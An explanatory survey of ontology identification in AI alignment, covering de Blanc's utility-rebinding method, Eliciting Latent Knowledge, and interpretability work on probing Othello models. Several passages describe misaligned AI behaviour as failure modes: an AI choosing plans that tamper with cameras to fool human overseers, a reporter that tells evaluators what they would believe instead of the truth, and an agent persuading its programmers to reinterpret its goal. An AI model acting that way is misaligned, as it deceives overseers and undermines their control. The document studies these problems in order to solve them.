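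Another option is to restrict the agent's hypotheses to a human-readable language that can still describe almost any environment. Arbital suggests dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent how variables influence one another over time. In such a network a program can at least look up the cause of a picture, which it can't do in an arbitrary piece of code. But the model may still be unreadable, because the network that predicts best might simulate some other program that in turn simulates the environment, much as AIXI-atomic falls back on its giant computer.

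If the model is readable, the designers can search it for something that fits a description. For carbon, they might look for an object that contains three kinds of smaller things, six of each, and attaches to four similar objects in a tetrahedron. They could run the search again after every ontology shift. But they have to guess how a future model will represent carbon when they write the search, and it may return several candidates.

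They could instead show the agent labelled pictures and define diamonds as whatever causes the pictures of diamonds. But the light and the camera also cause the pictures. Arbital also warns of a stranger failure, which it calls Christiano's hack. An agent clever enough to model distant superintelligences has to consider that one of them may be simulating agents just like it. A superintelligence that predictably commits to running enough of these simulations could make anything it liked the most probable cause of the agent's sensory data.

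Arbital seems to treat models with several levels as the most promising approach. An engineer thinks about an aeroplane's wing as a wing when calculating lift and as atoms when studying its chemistry. An agent with such a model might keep its concept of diamond at one level while the level below it changed. When the page was written, nobody had a formal account of probabilistic reasoning over such models, even for an agent with infinite computing power. Programmers could also inspect the model after each change, if they can read the changes fast enough or if most changes don't affect the relevant level.

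A commenter on the page argues that the diamond problem is misleading because nobody would write real human values directly into a fixed ontology. In the commenter's view, an agent would learn what "programmer" means from its perceptions, and could relearn it under new physics by the same mechanism. The commenter does accept that there is "some real problem" about getting agents to care about things in the world.

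This is a good argument against treating AIXI-atomic as a forecast. It is less reassuring about learned concepts, because an agent that learned "diamond" from examples must still extend the concept to cases the examples didn't settle, and new physics introduces such cases. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* gives a different reason for optimism by describing how training might produce an agent that values diamonds. However, a note from December 2022 says that the result is not meant to be a diamond maximizer, and calls it "extremely hard and anti-natural" to get an agent that settles on optimizing a single quantity of that kind.

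### De Blanc's method

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposed a formula for utility rebinding in very small world models, so Arbital's later claim that there are no candidate formulas at all is not quite right.

De Blanc first considers defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the ontology changes. The paper rejects this because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may manipulate it. Theorists still find the approach convenient. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which presents a formal model of an agent that revises its beliefs about causes, treats utility as a special variable and suggests that it is reasonable to assume the agent observes it after every action. The agent can then revise its causal beliefs without losing track of its utility, but only because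 the model assumes that the agent can observe it.

De Blanc's method applies to finite-state models. At each time step the agent takes an action x, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. The matrix Tˣ contains the transition probabilities for action x, with one column for each starting state, and the matrix A contains the probabilities of the observations in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models.

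To carry the goal across, de Blanc uses a map φ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state j is then an average of the old utilities:

U₁(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U₀(i)

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map ψ from old states to new ones (the paper writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse) and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Suppose the agent is in some state of the new model and takes action x. If we translate that state into the old model with φ, use the old model to predict what happens, and translate the result back with ψ, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions about observations should also agree.

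The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q), which is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes by someone who assumes Q when P is correct. Added up over the columns of each matrix, it gives the quantity that φ and ψ should minimize:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

(The printed formula garbles the two observation terms, but the paper's text makes clear what they should be.)

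De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five places. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search ten times from random starting points and found several local optima. In the best one, the two leftmost places in the new corridor correspond to the two leftmost in the old, the two rightmost to the two rightmost, and the middle place is split about equally between the old second and third. The right end gets a utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, which agrees with intuition.

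The map also handles a graded goal sensibly. If the old places had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. But the map predicts badly in the middle of the corridor. When the agent steps left from the fourth place, the translated prediction gives a 72% chance of the second place and only 27% of the third, where the agent actually arrives. The correspondence is exact at the ends because the agent can see them, and the goal happened to be at an end.

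De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors are replaced or when a model is continuous. In the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it premature to look for algorithms while so many philosophical questions about ontologies were open. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen this divergence, which changes when P and Q are swapped. The paper does assign the roles consistently, with the model's own matrix always as P and the translation as Q. The method's most serious problem, which can be shown with just two states, doesn't depend on the choice of divergence.

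### Two maps that fit equally well

Let the old model have states A and B. At each step the state switches with probability 0.1, and the agent gets a utility of 1 in A and 0 in B. The new model has states C and D, which also switch with probability 0.1. The agent's observations are the same in every state.

One map sends C to A and D to B, and another sends C to B and D to A. The old model reproduces the new one perfectly under either map, so every term in de Blanc's formula is zero, its minimum. But the agent values C under one map and D under the other. A search from a random starting point will pick one of these goals by chance.

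The reversal appears in the agent's behaviour if the agent has a second action that switches the state with probability 0.9. Both maps still fit perfectly. An agent that values C will use this action when it believes it is in D, and an agent that values D will use it when it believes it is in C.

A compromise map would send both C and D to an even mixture of A and B. Every state would then be worth ½, so the agent would have no reason to do anything. In the original case with one action, de Blanc's formula gives this map a score of about 2.1 bits, which ranks it below both opposite goals.

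No rule that returns a single map φ can fix this, because de Blanc's two requirements conflict here. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their state labels, and to match the states one to one when the models have identical structure. Swapping C and D leaves the new model unchanged, so a rule that ignores labels must send both to the same distribution, and the map is then no longer one to one.

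The fit score also doesn't show whether the goal has survived. De Blanc's corridor map fits poorly, scoring about 10 bits on the same formula, because four places can't reproduce the behavior of five, but it carries the goal across correctly. In the two-state case, the intended map and its exact opposite both get a perfect score of zero.

More information can break the tie. If a lamp is lit 80% of the time in A and C but only 20% of the time in B and D, the swapped map has a total divergence of 4.8 bits and the method chooses correctly. However, the lamp is then the only thing connecting the old states to the new ones, so the agent will value whichever new state lights it most often. Large world models probably have few exact symmetries, and very little else in chemistry bonds the way carbon does. The two-state case is therefore more a warning about the limits of matching models by structure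 alone than a prediction about diamonds.

### Clean, ambiguous and empty mappings

An ontology shift can leave an old concept with one clear successor, several, or none. Yudkowsky's *Rescuing the utility function* (2016) illustrates these outcomes with people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Moving particles can melt ice and warm cooler objects, so heat maps cleanly onto their kinetic energy. If these people had counted the "heat" of chilli peppers as the same thing as the heat of a fire, they would find that their concept corresponds to two different things. If they had valued heat only if it was basic to physics, nothing in the new ontology would qualify.

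Whether a concept has a successor depends partly on which of its features people insist on keeping. Many eighteenth-century scientists thought heat was a weightless fluid called caloric. No such fluid exists, yet few people would conclude that nothing is hot. The essay argues that by default people should value whatever the old thing turned out to consist of. It concedes that someone who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent, so consistency alone isn't a reason to prefer the default. The same choice may arise for some of the human concepts that alignment researchers most want to define.

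De Blanc's method can't represent the case where an old concept has no counterpart in the new model. Each column of φ must add up to 1, so every new state receives some average of the old utilities, even when nothing in the new model resembles what the agent used to value.

Ambiguous mappings can arise even for diamonds. Carbon-14 has six protons and eight neutrons. It bonds like ordinary carbon-12 but is heavier, and programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have decided whether it counts. Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone might know everything about the chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about it. Rebinding a goal to smaller parts can therefore involve a value judgement that data about the parts cannot supply.

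Stuart Armstrong has worked on extending concepts sensibly to such cases, which he calls concept extrapolation. Episode 18 of the AXRP podcast (2022), an interview with Armstrong, gives the example of mass after the discovery of special relativity. Newton's concept has two possible successors: rest mass, which is the same at every speed, and relativistic mass, which grows with speed by the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At the speed of an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so nobody before Einstein had reason to say which one they meant. At 99% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is about seven times rest mass.

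### Does optimization steer towards ambiguous cases?

Armstrong's *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019) proposes that an agent treat such situations as bad until it has some reason not to. Its main example is a race of willing slaves. Almost everyone objects to slavery, but part of the objection is that slaves don't want to be slaves, which doesn't apply here. Armstrong suggests an automatic penalty for situations in which the things usually associated with a strong preference no longer occur together. People could lift the penalty after reflection, as Armstrong thinks they reasonably might for changes in sexual norms.

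A commenter replied that this looks more like a theorem than an axiom. An agent that underrates a situation misses an opportunity, but an agent that greatly overrates one will bring it about. Suppose the agent knows that one clear option is worth 2 points. It also has ambiguous options worth 0 points each, and it misjudges each of them by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single ambiguous option has about a 2% chance of looking better than the clear one. With 100 of them and independent errors, the chance that at least one looks better is about 90%. So the search finds overrated options, which are likely to be among the ambiguous cases, even though it doesn't favor ambiguity itself.

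The commenter added that the penalty becomes unnecessary if the agent keeps track of its uncertainty. That is correct in this example, since an agent that knew how unreliable its estimates were would discount them. The advice is harder to apply when the uncertainty is about what the goal means. Say an agent must increase the mass of a 1 kg weight, and is 99% sure that its designers meant rest mass. It can bolt on 9 kg of metal, which scores 10 on both readings. Or it can accelerate the weight until its relativistic mass is 1,000 kg, which scores 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11. The agent accelerates the weight, although it is almost certain that this achieves nothing its designers wanted, because averaging over readings favours whichever reading offers the largest numbers.

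An agent that judged each option by its score under the least favorable interpretation of the goal would choose the metal, because acceleration scores only 1 if the designers meant rest mass. In the two-state case, though, the same rule gives C and D a worst score of 0 each, so the agent has no preference. Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers about ambiguous matches instead of optimizing a mixture of them. It also calls for a proof that the agent has no motive to influence how its goal is identified, so that what the goal refers to counts as a fact about the past. Otherwise the agent with the weight could raise its score by persuading its programmers to say they had meant relativistic mass.

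## Why is it hard to find the right variable inside a learned model?

De Blanc's method carries a goal from one world model to the next if the goal already refers to the right variables. The designers of a neural network usually don't have such a goal to start from. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network predicts well, and none of these numbers has a label such as "diamond" or "person". The designers have to find the variable that a definition refers to before they can link the definition to the network's world model.

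### What people's values refer to

John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* traces the difficulty to people caring mostly about latent variables in their world models, such as trees, cars and other people. They care very little about the patterns of light from which they infer these things. They care about the variables' true values, so someone who wants strangers to be happy would not settle for a convincing illusion of their happiness.

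But a latent variable has a definite meaning only inside a model. In the essay's example, a person wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with merely believing they are, yet there are no ghosts for an AI to help. Even when a variable matches something real, a system with a different model may have no single variable for it. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

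Watching what people do is not enough to solve it. Wentworth treats a person as an ideal agent who picks the action a with the highest expected utility. Suppose the person's utility is u = x + wy. Here x is something they can affect, y is the happiness of a stranger whom nothing they do will ever affect, and w is how much they care about that stranger. Then

E[u | a] = E[x | a] + w · E[y]

The last term is the same for every action, so the person behaves the same way whether w is zero or enormous. An AI that can affect the stranger's life needs to know w, but it can't learn w from the person's choices.

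Asking people what they prefer also has problems. An AI might show them pictures of possible worlds and ask for a ranking. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a distant country, which appears in the pictures only if news crews have filmed the mass graves. People rank a world low if they see the genocide and normally if they don't, so the AI learns that they prefer unreported genocides to reported ones. The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those. They would then have to predict the effects themselves, and their world models may have no place for some of the actions. A premodern thinker's model, for example, would have had no place for genetic engineering.

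If the AI adopts the person's world model, it will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but its own model may lack the inputs to the person's utility function. Wentworth thinks there is still hope for some concepts. Trees, for example, recur all over the Earth, and examining one helps to predict the next, so even an alien with a very different model could recognize the pattern. Later theorems give conditions under which a variable in one model must have a counterpart in another.

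### The diamond in the vault

A year later, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), restated the difficulty as a training problem. Its example is an automated vault that guards a diamond. A network called the predictor receives the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure goes through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

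Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But if the predictor correctly forecasts that a tampered camera will show a diamond, its internal state must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. They want to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

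The obvious approach is to train the reporter on cases that people can judge. A weak AI operates the vault, so any tampering is blatant, and people label the results. The developers then hope the reporter will also answer correctly when a stronger AI operates the vault.

To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayesian networks. The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A person's might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". A *direct translator* computes the person's variable from the predictor's by searching the points in space for the diamond. A *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions from the predictor to compute what a person who saw them would believe, and outputs that belief.

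| Case | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | yes | yes | yes |
| Obvious theft | no | no | no |
| Undetectable theft | yes, if anyone labels it | no | yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, where the reporters give the same answers and so get the same score. More data of that kind can't distinguish the reporters. Adding undetectable thefts would make the problem worse, because people would label them incorrectly and training would then penalize the direct translator for correct answers.

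In the notation D(L(world)), D is "the diamond is in the vault" and L is the reporter. If training produces the human simulator, L returns what people would believe about the diamond. The search procedure can then score well by finding plans that fool them.

### Better labels

Developers could try to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers do, such as a person who secretly plans the tampering and then labels the result. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws. The planner exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will get some labels wrong. A reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, will get them right but still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

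AI assistants could teach people such facts. Christiano and colleagues reply that a system able to explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more resources to train than the predictor itself. In their last variant, people adopt whatever world model predicts the videos best. This might fail as *The Pointers Problem* describes, because the best model may contain nothing that people recognize as a diamond. People could then label what the video shows but not what happened in the vault.

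Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized part of this argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their model, the evaluator who scores the answers is another participant with limited information. They define an evaluation simulator as an AI that always gives the answer the evaluator thinks most likely. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an AI can learn to predict, then every AI that does as well as possible under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor any of several equally successful AIs may still produce one.

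The second theorem shows only that training may go wrong, not that it will. It assumes that the developers and the AI use the same set of variables. Friedl and colleagues make this assumption to set aside differences of ontology, so training can fail in this way even when nobody has to solve the pointers problem first. The theorem leaves one way to avoid this failure, which is to prefer some successful AIs to others because of how they work internally.

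### Would a full solution need to know what people value?

One response to the ARC report considers what would follow from a complete solution to the problem. The solution would be a procedure that takes labelled easy cases and returns a reporter guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy ones.

People could trust that new answer, add the case to the easy ones and run the procedure again. They could also combine the old and new reporters into one that answers "yes" whenever either does, and the combination would be just as safe. As long as they can keep finding predictors that contain the necessary information, they should be able to continue until they have settled every case. The response acknowledges that it hasn't shown this. The process could add one case per round forever without covering an infinite set.

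Some of those cases seem to require more than facts. Suppose surgery turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs all work, but it will starve because no food on Earth can sustain it. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. People who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules could not have labelled either case in advance. The two cases differ because of what people value about dogs and diamonds, but the labels contained only answers to factual questions. The response therefore concludes, without proof, that no procedure could offer both guarantees from a finite set of easy cases.

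A commenter replied that the information was introduced by the assumption that every case has a true answer. Without that assumption, a reporter could answer "ambiguous" to the strange cases and still handle many hard cases that have a clear answer, such as a theft hidden by a faked video. A planner that accepts only plans with a clear "yes" would not need the ambiguous cases resolved. Another commenter noted that the argument depends on suitable predictors existing for every larger set of cases. This assumption becomes less plausible as the set includes more ambiguous cases, so its odd consequences are not surprising.

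The response had anticipated part of this. It argues that a reporter must stop giving definite answers at the right point, and that this point also depends on people's values, since the mirrored dog looks clearly healthy to anyone who doesn't know the chemistry. This is fair, but stopping too early does much less harm than stopping too late. A reporter that calls the mirrored diamond ambiguous only rules out a plan that nobody needs. The argument therefore works against a reporter that settles every case, but is much weaker against one that only has to keep a diamond safe. Refusing to answer is less of a solution for a concept such as health, where people may badly need an answer in the doubtful cases.

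### Is there a single right map?

Both reporters are maps from the predictor's variables to a person's. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, warns that a search for any map between the two models may find the human simulator. In the vault example there is a right answer, because the diamond is either there or not. But three arguments from twentieth-century philosophy suggest that the evidence may sometimes not determine a single right map, even in principle.

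W. V. Quine argued that observation underdetermines theory. In his view, two theories can agree on every possible observation and still contradict each other, and no reinterpretation of their terms will make them equivalent. This is much stronger than the claim that a limited set of data fits many theories. The two reporters illustrate only the weaker claim, since an inspector who opened the vault could tell which was right.

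Quine made a related claim about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). A speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Linguists can make either reading fit everything the speaker would ever say by adjusting how they translate other words. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

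Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), applies to reference within a single language. Suppose a name a refers to the object I(a), and a predicate P applies to the set of objects I(P). Let π be any rearrangement of all the objects that sends each one to a different place in the list, or leaves it where it is, without sending two to the same place. Under a new interpretation, a refers to π(I(a)) and P applies to the rearranged set π(I(P)). Then

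I(a) is in I(P) exactly when π(I(a)) is in π(I(P))

The sentence "a is P" is therefore true under the new interpretation exactly when it was true under the old one. The same holds for more complicated sentences, and Putnam showed how to choose the interpretations so that the truth values match in every possible situation. So even a complete list of true sentences would not determine what the words in them refer to.

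Putnam's rearrangement usually has to change what the predicates mean. In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and rotating the board by 180 degrees rearranges the squares without changing the meaning of "next to" or "in the same row". The first player can open with C5, D6, E3 or F4. The rotation swaps C5 with F4 and D6 with E3, and it turns every legal game into another legal game. Someone who received all possible games in an unfamiliar notation therefore could not tell which of two opposite corners was A1. The same kind of symmetry made de Blanc's method indifferent between a goal and its opposite.

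A common answer to Putnam is that causes fix reference, so "tree" refers to trees because trees cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that "cause" is also a word, so a rearrangement can change what it refers to as well. David Lewis objected that the causal connections themselves would fix reference, regardless of any theory about them. Lewis also thought that some properties are more natural than others, and that words refer to the natural ones where possible. Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage in this dispute because they can change a network's internal state and see what the change causes.

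### Matching any algorithm to any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how much such experiments can establish. It focuses on causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

One task is to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". A possible algorithm determines whether the giver was named first or second, stores this in a variable v, and outputs the other name. To test for v, researchers choose a reversible map φ that turns the network's activations (the numbers in one of its layers) into new coordinates, and they treat some of these coordinates as v. They run the network on one sentence, replace the coordinates for v with those from another sentence, undo φ, and run the rest of the network. The test succeeds if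 the network outputs the same name as the algorithm would after the same swap. The share of tests that succeed is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

The main theorem says that if φ can be any reversible map, every algorithm for the task passes this test perfectly in every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
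3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. For example, they prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely meet the second condition when their weights are random real numbers.

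The theorem holds because φ can compute v itself. No two inputs share the same activations, so φ can identify the sentence from them, compute v and write it into one coordinate. It can use the spare coordinates to record which sentence it was. When a researcher swaps in a different v, the coordinates form a combination that the network never produces on its own. The inverse of φ can therefore map this combination to any activations that lead to the right name, and the third condition guarantees that some exist. The researchers intervene on the network, but they use the map they are trying to test to decide what the intervention means. Putnam saw the same weakness in theories about causes.

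A map that exists in theory might still be impossible to learn, so the team trained some. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the 160-million and 410-million versions learn the name task. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm scored 100% in randomly initialized models of every size. In the largest model, which begins to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training. The scores of linear maps tracked the model's ability much more closely, and approached 100% only when the model was fully trained.

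The team found a similar pattern in a small network that takes two pairs of vectors and outputs "true" if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. The intermediate steps of the algorithm seemed to fade by the third layer when the team used linear maps, but appeared in every layer with non-linear maps. The best non-linear map scored over 80% even before the network was trained.

An untrained network breaks the fifth condition, so the theorem does not cover these results. The results also have limits. An algorithm that copies the first vector stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which the team attributes to the map's limited capacity. In the name task, a map trained on one set of names scored poorly on sentences with different names. A memorized lookup table would fail in the same way, so success on unfamiliar cases is better evidence that a map describes the network. Sutter and colleagues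 suggest that tests on unfamiliar cases should be central, but they do not say how far a map must generalize to be trusted.

### Simplicity and causal tests

The theorem implies that the map must be restricted in some way, but it is hard to justify a particular restriction without already knowing how the network stores information.

In the vault example, a preference for simplicity could favor the direct translator, which only needs a kind of dictionary, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole human world model. But Christiano and colleagues argue that the dictionary grows with the predictor's model. If that model describes the world in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, translating "there are two people in the room" takes more work each time. The human model stays the same size, so the human simulator may eventually be the simpler of the two.

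They were more hopeful about limiting computation time, because a direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. This would help if the training questions were hard enough that simulating a person's reasoning took a lot of computation. They had not found such a set of questions, but they could not rule one out.

Another proposal relies on the order in which the predictor computes its results. Its forecast of the video comes last, so a reporter that uses the forecast should need later results than one that tracks the diamond itself. Developers could therefore penalize reporters for using late results. The counterexample is a careful robber who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever notice. Once the tampering has succeeded, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the robber will take it is not yet settled.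 A reporter penalized for using late results can answer "safe" at that point.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews the 197 proposals submitted to its early 2022 contest, which awarded $274,000. One prizewinning idea was to require continuous answers. In an example, each robber in a series puts up a screen showing a fake picture of the room, twice as fast as the robber before. Once the screen goes up between two frames of the video, a person watching switches from believing "stolen" to believing "safe", although what happened in the room has hardly changed. A penalty for sudden jumps would therefore count against the human simulator, which reports what that person would believe. But a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where a small change such as inserting the word "not" greatly changes the meaning.

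These counterexamples are thought experiments. ARC wanted a method that would work for every predictor, so it rejected a proposal as soon as someone described a predictor that would defeat it. The penalties might still work on the networks that developers train. But each penalty relies on a guess about how those networks are organized, and the labels can't confirm it.

Researchers often look for a variable with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the variable from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. A causal test gives stronger evidence by changing the variable inside the network and checking whether the output changes as expected. Because of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, this test works only if the map between the activations and the variable is restricted in some other way, and most researchers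 restrict it to linear functions.

### Black or white, mine or yours

Experiments on networks that play Othello show how much a simple map can achieve, and how researchers can overlook one. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million lists of legal but otherwise random moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When the team removed every game that opened with C5 from the training data, about a quarter of the total, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorized games.

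The team then trained probes to read from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time, only a little better than the roughly 27% error rate on a network with random weights. Probes with one additional non-linear layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, against about 25% on the random network. Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one tile, and the model's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They concluded that the model represented the board internally, but not in a simple linear form.

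*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had been trained to predict the wrong variable. On the same model, a linear probe for "black, white or empty" was right at most 75% of the time, while one for "mine, yours or empty", where "mine" means the current player's colour, was right 99.6% of the time.

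A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let t be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then m = ct, and so

c = mt

If the model stores m and t, the colour c is their product, which no weighted sum can reproduce. Over many games, neither m nor t alone correlates much with c. The three variables are related like the key, the radio signal and the electricity reading in the earlier exclusive-or example. A linear probe for colour can therefore identify empty tiles but does no better than chance on the rest. About 53% of tiles are empty in Li and colleagues' data, so the probe should be right about 53% + 47%/2, or 76% of the time, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured. A non-linear probe can multiply m by t, which is why Li and colleagues' probes succeeded.

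The simpler map also passed a causal test. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the model's activations and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 using Li and colleagues' more elaborate method and 2.72 with no change to the activations. Adding the direction for "empty" to erase a disc gave an average of 0.02 errors. The probe had not been trained on the altered positions as such, and adding a single vector leaves much less room than a flexible non-linear function does for the map, rather than the model, to do the computation.

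Even so, the board explains only part of how the model chooses moves. In the second half of a game, the model often computes the legal moves before the layer where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may also use shortcuts, since an empty tile is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. Changing the model's internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model seems to use the board along with any shortcuts.

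Nanda and colleagues also give a practical reason for preferring linear maps. The internal state of a transformer is a sum of the outputs of its earlier parts, so a linear function of that state splits into one contribution from each part, and researchers can trace where a variable came from. This makes linear variables easier to study, but it doesn't show that networks store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues list later findings that suggest otherwise, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Some researchers count such shapes as linear in a broader sense, as long as the features still combine by addition and scaling. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only when there is a reason to think that the feature being sought is linear.

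The Othello researchers could test each guess against the real board, yet the first team still chose a variable that hid the simple answer. Researchers have no such check for human values, so if a linear probe for "this person is well off" fails, they can't easily tell whether the network lacks the concept or they have described it in the wrong terms.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, to see whether different networks represent the board in a similar way. Matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples gave up to 99% accuracy, and the features were very similar across models. All seven had learned the same small game from lists of moves, which makes agreement much easier than it would be for models of the wider world.

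## Can the link itself be formally defined?

In the cases so far, somebody had to measure, train or guess the link. An obvious reply is that researchers should define the link mathematically too. For example, engineers who worry that "the secret signal" might refer to the wrong thing can define it as the voltage on a particular wire.

But "voltage" and "wire" are symbols too. Let L₁ be the new definition, which computes the secret signal from a description of the circuit, and let L₂ be whatever produces that description from the circuit on the bench. The expression is now

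D(L₁(L₂(world)))

and L₂ is as informal as the old link was. The engineers could define its terms by means of electrons, but they would then need a third link, for electrons. Putnam answered causal theories of reference in much the same way, by pointing out that "cause" is another word.

This regress is vicious only if every step leaves the problem as hard as it was before. Each step leaves only the innermost link undefined, so a step helps if that link is easier to get right than the one it replaced. Device-independent cryptography helps in this way, because it replaces a model of every detector with a few conditions on the rooms and the random settings. Defining a wire by its electrons does not help, because nobody can list the electrons and a better physical theory might not include electrons at all.

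The regress could also end at something that every adequate world model contains, whatever its ontology. Natural latents are one candidate, and two other proposals use computation. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so agents with very different theories of physics should still agree on what a given program outputs.

### Agents without fixed inputs

De Blanc rejected the simpler option of defining the goal only in terms of the agent's own inputs, because the agent may manipulate them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems, gives a second reason to reject it, since an agent inside its world has no clearly defined inputs.

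The survey contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Emmy "is playing real life" and is made of the same kind of matter as everything around her. To say what Emmy's inputs are, somebody must first specify which physical object is Emmy and which events in it count as seeing. If the world is much larger than she is, it may contain copies of her, and "what Emmy sees" then refers to several events in different places.

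Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, call the missing statement a bridge rule. It translates between fundamental physics and the agent's inputs, such as the pixels of a camera. They argue that an agent which reasons outwards from its inputs will overrate their importance. Such an agent favours simple hypotheses, and "every pixel is black" is a simple event from its point of view. A hypothesis in which physics changes once every pixel is black is therefore only slightly more complex than one in which physics never changes. The agent would have to take seriously the idea that covering its camera with a towel could change the laws of physics.

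A bridge rule could instead map physics to the ontology of the agent's goal. Kosoy and Appel considered attaching such a map to every hypothesis, but rejected the idea because it has the same faults. "All the paperclips are red" would become a suspiciously simple event, and a distant superintelligence could run simulations in which the map was especially simple, much as in Christiano's hack.

### Goals about computations

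Kosoy and Appel propose that value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the physical states themselves. A diamond maximizer's goal would refer to programs that simulate whatever physics its designers used to define diamond. Each hypothesis about the universe can then have its own ontology, provided the agent can work out which programs a universe fitting that hypothesis runs.

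The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that infra-Bayesianism is for situations where the agent's hypotheses may not include the true environment. Emmy is in that situation because she is too small to store an exact model of a world that contains her. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss. For technical reasons, the probabilities in each distribution may add up to less than 1.

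A physicalist hypothesis Θ is a set of this kind over pairs (y, x). Here x is a state of the physical universe, in whatever ontology the hypothesis uses, and y is a possible list of every program's outputs. The set of all such lists is Γ. Most contain mistakes, but the agent has to consider them because it doesn't know what most programs output.

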